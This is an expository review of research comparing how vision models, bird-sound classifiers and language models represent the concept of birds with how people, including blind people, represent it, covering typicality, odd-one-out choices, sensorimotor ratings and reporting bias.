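Many current vision systems learn from pictures with captions instead of fixed labels. In CLIP and SigLIP 2, one network turns a picture into a vector and another does the same for a phrase such as "a photo of a waterbird". The system chooses the phrase whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the picture's. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, report that backgrounds still mislead such models. The vector for a scene is roughly the sum of a part for the object and a part for the background, so they used artificial pictures to train a model to disregard the background. Their model was the first to exceed 90 percent accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background in Waterbirds after training only on pictures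 where every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land.

Making a model larger doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models with up to 3.6 billion parameters. In one test, similar to Waterbirds, a model had to tell city cars from country cars when both the background and an object beside the car, such as a cow, were misleading. The number of parameters had almost no correlation (0.05) with the score on the worst combination of car, background and object, while the amount of training data had a moderate one (0.41). Careful selection of the data also helped. Models trained on one filtered collection of about two billion pictures averaged 79 percent on the worst combination, compared with 54 percent for an unfiltered collection of similar size. Two models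 that were almost equally good at recognizing ordinary pictures scored 86 and 31 percent. So whether a current vision model's "bird" includes the pond depends largely on which pictures it learned from, and is hard to predict from its general score.

### Recordings of birds

Bird-sound systems learn from actual birds more directly than a language model does. *Perch 2.0* (van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that learned from 1.54 million recordings, including 1.37 million of birds. Most came from Xeno-canto and iNaturalist, two collections that the public contributes to.

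Perch 2.0 works on five seconds of sound at a time. It first converts the sound into a spectrogram, which shows how loud each of 128 bands of pitch is at each of 500 moments. A network with 12 million parameters, tiny compared with a language model, turns the spectrogram into 1,536 numbers. From these it computes a score for each of 14,795 labels, nearly all of them names of species. During training, the researchers often mixed several recordings together, and the system had to identify every animal in the mixture, however faint.

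Van Merriënboer and colleagues tested Perch 2.0 on BirdSet, a collection of recordings from the United States, Peru and Colombia. These capture whole soundscapes, whereas in most of the training recordings someone had pointed a microphone at one animal. The system's first choice was correct 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 61.3 percent for the previous version of Perch. The researchers put more trust in another measure, which is how often the system scores a clip containing a given species higher for that species than a clip without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and Perch 2.0 reached 0.908.

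BirdNET, an earlier system of the same kind, also learned from a large collection of labeled bird recordings. In *Global birdsong embeddings enable superior transfer learning for bioacoustic classification*, Ghani, Denton and colleagues (2023) found that the embeddings of such systems are useful for identifying other animals too. In *Perch 2.0 transfers 'whale' to underwater tasks*, Burns, Harrell and colleagues (2025) report that the same is true for whales, although Perch 2.0 learned from almost no recordings of sea mammals. Van Merriënboer and colleagues suggest that learning from birds carries over so well because birdsong is extremely varied and land vertebrates produce sound in similar ways. If they are right, much of what Perch 2.0 has learned is about voices in general rather than about birds.

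None of the species labels is "bird". A robin's song and a crow's call get different labels, and nothing requires the system to treat the two as the same sort of thing. Bats, which the Itza' class with birds, have no labels. The researchers removed them because the spectrogram stops at 16 kilohertz and can't represent their calls. The system can't detect a silent bird, and a thrush's song played through a good loudspeaker could produce the same scores as a live thrush.

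Perch 2.0 would do no better than ZOOKEEPER on Yuret's questions, since a recording of a song doesn't reveal where the eggs are. A language model can answer all of them, but one trained only on text can't tell that there is a wren in the hedge. It would be odd to say only that both lack experience of birds, when one has what the other is missing.

### Four things a system may lack

Someone who says that a machine lacks experience of birds may mean that it lacks *perception*, in that no signal from a bird reaches it. This is true of ZOOKEEPER, SNePS and a text-only language model, although the language model has a vast number of reports from people who did perceive birds. An image classifier and Perch 2.0 do get light or sound from real birds, but only as still pictures or five-second clips, and each through only one sense.

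They may instead mean that it lacks *action*. A child who runs at pigeons finds out how close she can get before they fly off. Perch 2.0 can't learn this way, because people decided where to point the microphone and when to switch it on. Rapaport mentions his colleague Stuart Shapiro's suggestion that a computer would need only a camera and a pointing finger to attach meaning to its symbols. That equipment would let the computer perceive and act a little, though far less than a child does when she chases a pigeon.

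A third possibility is *bodily need*. People keep hens because they get hungry, and a farmer whose flock falls ill may lose their livelihood. A robot that guards a vineyard from starlings could perceive the birds, drive them away, and learn from what they do next, but it won't go hungry if they eat the grapes. Nothing about birds is good or bad for it unless its designers have given it something it must maintain to keep working.

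The last is *consciousness*, in the sense that there is something it is like to hear a blackbird at dawn. Adding a camera gives a system perception, whether or not it also makes the system conscious. Even if the vineyard robot did its job perfectly, we might still be unsure whether it felt anything. Hardly anyone would say ZOOKEEPER has feelings, but philosophers disagree about whether large language models do, and about what evidence could settle the question.

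It is possible to have some of these four without the others. A cat watches birds, stalks them, gets hungry for them and almost certainly experiences them consciously, but it has no word for them. A text-only language model has the word and very likely none of the rest. A person blind from birth lacks sight but has everything else on the list.

If we attribute a difference between a machine's concept and ours to missing experience, we therefore need to specify which kind of experience is missing. If a language model misjudged the colors of common birds, we would first suspect its lack of sight, and a camera might correct the error. A camera would be much less likely to help if the model misunderstood why people keep hens.

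## Where do machine and human concepts come apart when measured?

If a language model's conception of birds differs from a person's, the difference might show up in the vectors inside the model, in its answers to questions about birds, or in its open-ended writing about them. Researchers have looked in all three places and haven't found the same difference in each. Some of the disagreement comes from testing different models, but much of it comes from using different methods.

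### Typical birds inside the model

People rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a chicken. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) looked for the same differences in typicality in the vectors of more than 40 language models. For comparison, they digitized three classic sets of human judgments, two from Rosch and one from McCloskey and Glucksberg, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories.

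The researchers first tested whether models group items as people do. An algorithm sorted the items' vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories, without access to the category names. The researchers then compared the clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. At a model's best layer, the score was typically about 0.55, so items that people class together tend to have neighboring vectors. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

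The score depends heavily on where in the model it is measured. For context-free embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for tokens before taking any surrounding words into account, Shani and colleagues give an average of about 0.45, but their results for the separate data sets list no model above 0.3.

To test typicality, they computed the cosine similarity between the vector for "robin" and the vector for "bird", did the same for every other item and its category, and checked whether the items came out in the order people had put them in. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation. These are some of the results for context-free embeddings:

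| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text network (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion parameters) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Most of the models that generate text scored below 0.2. We shouldn't expect any model to reach 1, since even the San Diego students' ratings of birds correlated with Rosch's at only 0.71. But 0.16 is a long way below that. (The figures in the table cover each whole data set, with birds alongside furniture and vegetables, so the comparison is rough.)

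Surprisingly, word2vec, a method from 2013, does much better than Llama, probably because the test uses context-free vectors, which suits word2vec. That vector is word2vec's entire representation of a word, whereas Llama processes it further through dozens of layers. Llama also splits the items into about two tokens each on average, so its vectors often don't represent whole words. In addition, a context-free vector has to cover every sense of a word, such as "robin" the name and "robin" the bird.

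Shani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with vectors taken from inside the models while they processed a short sentence, "This is a robin." Most of the correlations were even weaker. However, the vectors came from the layer that best separated the categories from each other, and a layer that separates birds from furniture well may represent differences among birds poorly. The test also requires a model's vectors, which companies don't release for their most capable models, so the researchers did not test any version of Claude or GPT-5.

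### What a tidy category costs

Shani and colleagues explain the mismatch by a difference in priorities. Calling something a bird saves effort, because you needn't keep track of which bird it is, but it also loses detail. They score any way of sorting items into clusters by adding up two costs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(\log_2 |X| - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c} |C_c| \log_2 |C_c|\Big) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \in c} \lVert e_i - \bar{e}_c \rVert^2$$

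Here $|X|$ is the number of items, $|C_c|$ is the number in cluster $c$, $e_i$ is the vector of item $i$, and $\bar{e}_c$ is the average vector of cluster $c$. The first part measures how many bits an item's cluster gives about which item it is, and is 0 if everything is in one cluster. The second part measures how far items lie from their cluster's average, so it grows when a cluster groups dissimilar items. The weight $\beta$ was 1 in the main comparison, and a lower total is better.

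Suppose each vector is a single number, with robin and sparrow at 1, duck at 2 and penguin at 4. If all four are in one cluster, the first term is 0 and the second is 1.5, for a total of 1.5. If the penguin has its own cluster, the first term rises to 0.81 but the second falls to 0.17, for a total of 0.98. The lower total means this measure favors separating the penguin from the other birds.

Clusters made from the models' vectors scored lower than the human categories, however many clusters the algorithm made. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve detail for flexible reasoning.

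This conclusion goes further than the result. The clustering algorithm works by reducing the spread within clusters, so its clusters were bound to do well on that measure. The human categories have no vectors of their own, so their spread has to be measured in the model's vectors, where any categories drawn up on other grounds will look inefficient. People group penguins with robins because both have feathers and lay eggs, and because biologists class both as birds, not to minimize distances between Llama's vectors. The score also had no clear relation to ability. Across 13 models, its correlation with results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was only −0.20. The comparison does show that the human class of birds isn't the most compact one available in the models' vectors, but it doesn't show that the models have lost the details about penguins.

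### Choosing the odd one out

A single number for the similarity between "robin" and "bird" leaves out much of how people think about birds. Psychologists can learn more by showing people three objects at a time and asking which is least like the other two. *Centaur* (2024), which describes a model of human behavior trained on psychology experiments, includes examples of such trials. In one, a participant saw a pheasant, a sponge and an orchid and picked the sponge, presumably because the other two are alive.

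From enough such choices, researchers can work out a vector for each object. Each entry says how much the object has of some property, and the entries are adjusted until they predict the choices. For objects $i$, $j$ and $k$ with vectors $x_i$, $x_j$ and $x_k$,

$$P(k \text{ is the odd one out}) = \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot x_j)}{\exp(x_i \cdot x_j)+\exp(x_i \cdot x_k)+\exp(x_j \cdot x_k)}.$$

If the two entries stand for "animal" and "flies", a robin might be (2, 1), a penguin (2, 0) and an aeroplane (0, 1.5). The dot product is 4 for the robin and the penguin, 1.5 for the robin and the aeroplane, and 0 for the penguin and the aeroplane. The aeroplane is then the odd one out with a probability of 91 percent.

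Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, applied the method to ChatGPT-3.5 and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which accepts pictures. The 1,854 objects allow over a billion trios, so they used the 4.7 million that people had already judged from photographs. They gave Gemini photographs too, and gave ChatGPT the objects' names with short descriptions. They derived 66 dimensions for each model, to match the number that others had found for people.

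Many of the models' dimensions were similar to human ones, with 31 of ChatGPT's 66 and 42 of Gemini's correlating above 0.4 with a human dimension. Both models had dimensions for animals and for food. People also had dimensions for white, red and black, which the models lacked. ChatGPT had separate dimensions for wild animals and for livestock, which would tend to place a hen farther from an eagle even though both are birds.

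The missing colors are weaker evidence of a difference in concepts than they seem. People saw photographs of the objects, while ChatGPT got dictionary-style definitions, which usually don't mention the color of the object pictured. Du and colleagues note that a language model's choices are closer to people's when it gets descriptions of the actual pictures. Both models are also several years old.

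People don't fully agree on these choices either. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* derived concepts from verbal descriptions and also used them to predict which item people would pick as the odd one out. Its predictions fell short of about 68 percent accuracy, which is roughly the best possible given how often people choose differently.

Even when a system makes the same choices as people, it may base them on different properties. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared people with VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. They calculated its choices from its vectors for 24,102 photographs and derived 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people. The overall patterns of similarity correlated at 0.55. But raters who didn't know whether a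 dimension came from people or the network judged that most of the human dimensions were about what things are, while most of the network's were about how things look or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same visual bias.

One human dimension and one network dimension both seemed to represent animals. The human dimension was consistently high for animals, but the network's was very low for some photographs of animals and high for some things that aren't animals, including cages and mesh. A network like that could group a caged canary with a caged parrot, as a person would, but partly because of the bars. Mahner and colleagues found that, for a sizable share of the choices on which the network and people agreed, the two relied on very different dimensions.

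Some of these differences are easy to reduce. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared vision networks with people on the same collection of objects. A network's training data and objective affected its agreement with people more than its architecture or size did. The researchers then used human choices to learn a linear transformation, a fixed rule for scaling and mixing the entries of a network's vectors. The transformation substantially improved agreement on photographs that had not been used to learn it, and on two other sets of human judgments.

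This kind of transformation can only change how much each part of the vectors counts, not add information they lack. In the example, suppose a network gives flight twice the weight, so that the robin becomes (2, 2) and the aeroplane (0, 3). The robin is now paired with the aeroplane, and the penguin is the odd one out with a probability of 88 percent. Halving the second entry restores the human answer. Where such a repair works, the network's vectors already contained the distinctions people draw, but with different weights.

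### What comes to mind first

All these tasks supply the objects to compare. Another approach is to give a word and record what people or models say about it. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) did this with 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, each model listed four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. The instructions gave "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun" as example answers for "sympathy". A hug is something you feel with the body, friends are social, joy is an inner state, and the sun is only an association. The researchers sorted all the answers into these four kinds and compared the proportions with those from an earlier study of people.

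The models gave more associations and fewer inner states than people did. The best model correlated with people at about 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled each other more than they resembled people.

The people in that study were German speakers responding to German words, while the models answered in English, which may explain some of the gap. The language difference can't explain all of it, because a second experiment used English data on 236 abstract words and had a similar result, with a best score of 0.36 and a human ceiling of 0.91. The ceilings are also hard to reach because they measure how closely one group's average matches another's. A single person's four or five answers would match much less well, and ten runs of one model may be more like one person answering ten times than like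 ten people.

The gap was smaller for concrete words like "bird". On 119 concrete words in the second experiment, the models scored between 0.29 and 0.53, against a ceiling of 0.92. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude from this that the problem is specific to abstract concepts, but even the highest score was well below the ceiling.

For concrete words, the researchers sorted the answers into what kind of thing it is ("an animal"), what the thing is like ("has feathers"), where or when people meet it ("in a tree"), and what people think or feel about it. The scores compare the shares of these kinds of answer across many words. A model that wrote "has fur" and "has four legs" for "bird" would get the same credit as one that wrote "has feathers" and "has two legs", because all four describe what the thing is like. A model that preferred to mention nests, trees and bird tables could lose credit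 even if everything it wrote was true, so a low score can reveal an unusual habit of describing things but not a false belief about birds.

Chlapanis and colleagues also asked the models directly to rate how strongly they related each of 751 nouns to color, sound, emotion, movement and ten other aspects of experience. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76. The researchers reported a human ceiling of 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another, so the model was either somewhat short of people or about level with them. Larger models did better, except on self-motion, which ought to matter for birds. On that, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.39 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 0.12. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) likewise found models weakest on features that come from the senses and the body.

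### Emotions with sharper edges

Current models may also be too consistent. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), 72 Americans and eight models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, rated everyday situations on 17 scales, such as how pleasant the situation was and how much effort it took. The 270 situations covered 15 emotions, and each description named the emotion. For example, a participant might be asked to imagine a certain event and feeling guilty about it.

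All eight models rated different cases of the same emotion more uniformly than people did, and their ratings differed more from one emotion to another. A simple statistical classifier that identified the emotion from the ratings scored 0.26 for people and between 0.63 and 0.80 for the models, where 1 is perfect. The two newest commercial models had the sharpest categories. Models also agreed with each other about an emotion more closely than different groups of people did.

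Each situation averaged fewer than four human ratings per scale, so chance variation will have blurred the human categories somewhat. The researchers report that the results hold after correcting for this. Leaving out the name of the emotion made the models' categories less sharp, but they were still sharper than people's.

This may not hold for birds. Guilt varies from one person and occasion to another, and there is nothing outside people to check it against. People already draw an unusually sharp boundary around "bird", so a model could hardly be much stricter about which animals count. Any excess tidiness would have to be in how it conceives of birds. For example, it might describe a hen in much the same way whether she was a child's pet, a farmer's stock or somebody's dinner, while people's descriptions would vary.

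### Looking inside, asking and watching

Du and colleagues compared two of these methods on the same models. They derived similarities among 48 objects from each model's odd-one-out choices and from the cosines between its internal vectors. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 but only 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which also accepts pictures. Qwen2-VL's choices correlated with people's judgments at 0.70 and its vectors at only 0.42, so someone who looked only at the vectors would have concluded that the model represents objects quite differently from people.

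The cosine between two vectors depends on all their entries, including those irrelevant to a given question. When a model answers a question, later computation can pick out the entries that matter. So a model may have the information that robins are typical birds even though its vector for "robin" isn't especially close to its vector for "bird". This is a serious limitation of the typicality results, because Shani and colleagues compared people's answers with models' vectors and didn't ask any model how good an example of a bird a robin is.

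Asking a model for ratings may not reveal its own concept of a bird. Rosch's ratings have been in print for half a century, and a model can give human-like ratings because its training text includes discussions of how people rate birds. Similarly, an ornithologist might consider a vulture as good an example of a bird as any other and still predict correctly that students would rate it lower. Questions that name the property to rate, such as movement, also help the model, because it doesn't have to come up with the property itself.

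Tests of free use don't give the answerer that help, but their results depend on the instructions and on what the answerer thinks the task is for. In the second experiment by Chlapanis and colleagues, answerers had to give clues that would let a partner guess the word. Someone playing that game will leave out things that are true of birds but don't help the partner.

The results can therefore change with the task even for one model. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that similarities derived from a model's lists of features accounted for 89 percent of the variation in people's direct ratings of similarity, but those derived from its judgments about which of two words was more like a third accounted for only 69 percent. People were more consistent across such tasks. But this was an early model, and the study of emotions found models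 more consistent than people. That study also asked both groups which scales best separate one emotion from another. The models' answers agreed moderately well with their own ratings (correlations of up to 0.55), while people's hardly agreed at all (0.06).

None of the three methods directly tests whether a system has a concept of a bird. None of the theories discussed earlier requires a system to judge some birds more typical than others, and someone who thought all birds equally good examples would still have the concept. Asking and watching mostly reveal a system's conception of birds. If Shea is right that a concept gives access to a mixed store of information, then a model's conception includes what it can supply when asked as much as what it offers first. If a model doesn't mention that birds sing but can explain birdsong on request, the omission is weak evidence of a gap in its conception.

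Evidence from inside a model is more relevant when it shows what an internal state does than when it shows how close two vectors are. Chlapanis and colleagues found a feature in a small model, Gemma 3 4B, that tracked people's ratings of sensory content. When they held it at a high value, the share of sensory and bodily properties in the model's lists rose by about five percentage points. A similar experiment could look for a state that represents birds and change it. If the change affected the model's ratings of robins, its descriptions of hens and its conclusions about whether an ostrich hatches from an egg, that would be good evidence that the model uses a single representation of birds in all three tasks. This would count as evidence that the model has a concept of birds even if it rated a chicken as a better example of a bird than a robin.

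## Is missing experience what causes the difference?

Language models match people least well on the features of things that people know through their senses and bodies. Missing experience would explain this, but so could the training task, what writers leave unsaid, or a test that fails to bring out information the model has.

### Rating words for sight, touch and movement

Xu and colleagues compared four models with people on 4,442 English words, using two existing collections of human ratings. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on scales such as how good or bad the thing is, how exciting it is and how easy it is to imagine. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience a thing through each of six senses (the usual five and the sense of what is going on inside the body) and through actions with five parts of the body. For "bird", a participant would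 rate how much she experiences birds by seeing them, hearing them, using her hands and so on.

When the researchers asked the models the Lancaster questions, the models replied that they had no body and couldn't experience anything. The researchers therefore asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. With this wording, the test measures how well a model can report human experience.

The rank correlation between GPT-4's ratings and people's was 0.93 for how good or bad a thing is, 0.93 for how concrete it is, 0.91 for how easy it is to imagine, 0.76 for how much it involves touch, and 0.66 for how much it involves the hands and arms. It was only 0.64 for how exciting a thing is, even though that isn't directly about the senses. People disagree a lot about what is exciting, so no model could match all of them.

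To allow for this, Xu and colleagues compared how well a model agreed with individual people to how well those people agreed with each other. On the seven features that don't directly involve the senses or the body, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other in 16 of 28 comparisons. They did so in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for bodily action, and all six of those involved GPT-4.

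The researchers also compared how the ratings arranged the words, such as whether "pasta" was closer to "noodles" than to "roses". For the two ChatGPT models, similarity to people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensory features, but 0.21 lower for movement than for the non-sensory features. For the two Google models, it was about 0.23 lower for the senses and 0.22 lower for movement. On average, similarity falls from non-sensory to sensory to motor features, but neither family of models shows an even decline. Xu and colleagues suggest that movement is hardest either because people write about it less or because learning about it takes a body, but the ratings can't show which explanation is right.

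To look for an effect of training on pictures, they compared GPT-4 and Gemini, which they count as trained on text and pictures, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which they count as trained on text alone. They first used the human ratings to measure how strongly each of the 18 features correlates with vision. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a thing is to imagine and 0.01 for taste. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 tended to be larger on features with a higher correlation, and the correlation accounted for 70 percent of the variation in that advantage across features. For Gemini's advantage over PaLM, the figure was 26 percent.

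This is weaker evidence for an effect of pictures than it looks. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than pictures, and the companies haven't published the training details. It also isn't clear that GPT-4 was trained on pictures. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, treat another version of GPT-4 from 2023 as trained only on text. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4, so a model can apparently reach GPT-4's level on these ratings without pictures.

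### Teaching a model to give human ratings

If the gap comes from missing experience, more text about human experience shouldn't do much to close it. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave a model something even more limited than text, which was numbers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, by training it further on a narrow task. The 25,938 training examples were the Lancaster ratings of 2,358 words for all eleven senses and body parts. They then tested the model on 1,572 other words.

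The correlation between the model's arrangement of the test words and people's rose from 0.19 before this training to 0.72 after it. For seven of the eleven senses and body parts, the correlation with human ratings rose above 0.8. A model that had learned only from Dutch ratings of the senses reached 0.58 on the English words. It also improved from 0.11 to 0.35 on movement, which the Dutch ratings didn't cover.

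The model saw no birds during this process. If "heron" was one of the test words, the ratings of other words couldn't have given the model any specific information about herons. To rate "heron" well, it had to convert what it already knew about herons into numbers, as it had learned to do from the examples. Much of the original gap must therefore have arisen because the model failed to use information it already had, so missing experience can't explain all of it.

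The untrained model's worst result supports this reading. Its ratings for vision correlated with people's at −0.08, slightly worse than guessing, even though GPT-4o-mini accepts pictures as well as text. A model that can describe a photograph of a heron almost certainly has some information about whether people see herons. More likely, it didn't use the scale as people do. The correlation for taste improved least with training, from 0.36 to 0.56, partly because of the human data. People rated most words below 1 out of 5 for taste, so the order of the words depended largely on tiny differences.

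The success doesn't show that the model now has something like sensory experience, although Wu and colleagues write of steering models toward "more embodied, grounded patterns". A printed table of the human ratings would match people perfectly on this measure without having any such experience. What the model learned was also fairly specific to the task. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions about perception instead, its ratings hardly improved on most of the senses and body parts. For touch, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.53, compared with 0.83 after training on the English ratings.

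### The same model with and without pictures

*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after they learned from pictures. The test questions were entirely in text but required knowing which kinds belong to which, for example that a scene with a robin in it also has a bird in it. The versions trained with pictures often did better. But further analysis indicated that their knowledge of kinds had hardly changed, and that they had become better at using it in the task. Here pictures had much the same effect as the ratings had on GPT-4o-mini.

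People may connect words with perception more closely than this. In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott discusses the theory that people understand a sentence like "The eagle is in the sky" by simulating what it would be like to see the eagle. Trott finds considerable evidence that people do simulate, but less convincing evidence that understanding requires it. If a model with vision worked the same way, it should use what it had learned from pictures of eagles when it processes the word "eagle".

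Missing experience often isn't the cause, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). The paper studies models that join a language model to a vision network, including Qwen 2.5 and Pixtral, and compares the language model before and after the joining. It uses models that did better on a task with images than on the same task in text, to ensure that the vision network supplied the necessary information. Given only the text, the models made poor use of visual representations, though training on their own outputs could help. Such a model might do well with a photograph of an ostrich but badly with the word "ostrich", and a lack of ostrich pictures wouldn't explain the difference.

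The effect of pictures also depends on the kind of model. *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots, 2025) found that visual training helped networks that process written words to separate words by meaning. It didn't help networks that process speech, whose representations still depended mostly on how words sound. A speech network trained with pictures of finches could therefore still represent "finch" much like "pinch", because the two words sound alike.

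Pictures can have a lasting effect on how a small model represents individual words. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) trained models on ten million words, roughly as much language as a child receives. A model's word vectors normally start out random, but in one model, the vectors for words that label parts of pictures started from a vision network's description of those parts. A matched model started from random vectors. All later training used only text and was the same for both models. At the end, the visual start was still detectable in the first model's vectors. That model also predicted those words better and did consistently better on a test of which objects have which properties, so the early visual information must have caused the difference. The experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain if both models had trained on billions of words.

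### People who have never seen a bird

People blind from birth talk about birds with everyone else but have never seen one, so studying them is another way to separate sight from language. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 blind and 20 sighted adults cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or in print. The participants sorted the cards into groups by shape, by skin texture and by color.

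Blind and sighted participants' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but at only 0.35 for color. When sorting by shape or texture, both groups kept the pigeon, crow, swan and flamingo apart from sea animals and from four-legged land animals. When sorting by color, sighted participants put the swan with the polar bear and the sheep, the flamingo with the pig, and the crow with the gorilla and the panther. Blind participants formed no such clusters.

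The blind participants agreed with the sighted participants most about shape. The sighted participants could describe their color groups in a word or two and mostly chose the same words, while their descriptions of the shape groups were long and varied. This suggests that blind people don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering what sighted people tell them, because then they should do best on whatever is easiest to describe.

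Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from its kind. Someone who knows that birds have feathers and that a pigeon is a bird can work out that a pigeon has feathers. When asked to choose between skin, scales, feathers and fur, all of the sighted participants and 90 percent of the blind ones chose feathers for the pigeon. The same reasoning can lead to mistakes. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. But it can also be more accurate than sight. More than half of the blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, while most of the sighted ones said skin because the scales are too fine to see easily.

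In another task, participants chose which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich differed most in shape from the other two. Of the sighted participants, 65 percent picked the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and legs. Of the blind participants, 63 percent picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. People can infer many of the features birds share from knowing that they are birds, but little about how birds differ. This knowledge also doesn't help with color, since swans, crows and flamingos are all birds but have different colors.

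This may be why blindness makes an unusually large difference to how people compare birds. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2024) had blind and sighted adults rate how similar pairs of words are in meaning, with each pair taken from one of eight categories. The two groups agreed least about birds. Blind people also agreed less with each other about birds (an average correlation of 0.19) than sighted people did (0.44), though sighted people's judgments also varied considerably. Missing sight is the most likely cause of these differences between the groups, because they live in the same culture and speak the same language.

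Blind people still have their other senses, though, so we can't treat them as text-only learners. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* describes properties such as size and shape as "remappable", meaning that people usually learn them by sight but can learn them through another sense. Someone who has felt a beak can understand a description of a toucan's bill better than someone who has felt nothing. So blind people's extensive knowledge of birds doesn't prove that a model could learn as much from text.

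In a study by Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 estimated how many colors each of 60 manufactured objects would have. All three gave higher numbers for objects whose purpose calls for color, such as a fairy tale book, than for objects like an instruction manual. The blind participants' estimates correlated with those of a sighted comparison group at 0.59 on average, and GPT-4's correlated with each group's at about 0.50. When the researchers looked only at differences within pairs of similar objects, such as the two books, GPT-4 agreed with the blind participants (0.60) but not reliably with the sighted ones (0.23). This fits the idea that the model lacked the same information as the blind participants, but 30 pairs provide only weak support. A person can also work out from a book's purpose that it is colorful, but has no comparable way to work out that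 a robin's breast is red.

### Why nobody mentions that the crow is black

Kim and colleagues assumed that if color is easy to describe, people will describe it. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, tested this assumption in 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the 30 animals, the color that speakers mentioned most often was not the typical one. "White elephant" was more common than "gray elephant". When speakers gave an animal a color, it was the typical one only 25 percent of the time.

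This is an example of reporting bias, which is the tendency of people to mention what is unusual and leave out what their audience already knows. Suppose that one crow in a hundred is white. A writer who sees a black crow will nearly always just write "a crow", and we can suppose that she mentions the color 1 percent of the time. If the crow is white, she mentions it half the time. Among the crows whose color appears in her writing, the proportion of white ones is then

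$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.34.$$

Someone who learned about crows only by counting these phrases would think that a third of them are white. More writing of the same sort wouldn't help, because the proportion wouldn't change. But one sentence in a field guide, "Crows are black", could correct the mistake for a reader who gave it more weight than the count. People blind from birth do learn the colors of things when others state them often enough. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues point out that most of them agree that school buses are yellow, which they can only have learned from being told.

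The difference in knowledge of color therefore has two possible explanations. The first is missing experience. John Locke thought that blind people could learn a statue's shape from a description but not its color, because they had felt shapes but had never experienced color. Kim and colleagues admit that their results don't rule this out. The second is that there were no descriptions to learn from. The school bus example favors the second explanation for knowing which color a thing has, but not for knowing what the color looks like.

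Reporting bias matters less for features that a whole kind shares. Hardly anyone writes "a feathered pigeon", but a learner can infer that pigeons have feathers from a few statements that birds have feathers and a lot of evidence that pigeons are birds. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, found information about animals' appearance in word vectors that an algorithm had learned entirely from text. The vectors partly reproduced how people sorted Kim's animals, though much less well for color than for shape. They could also be used to classify animals as having scales, skin, fur or feathers more accurately than chance. Lewis and colleagues argue that blind people might learn what animals look like from the same patterns of words, without reasoning about kinds.

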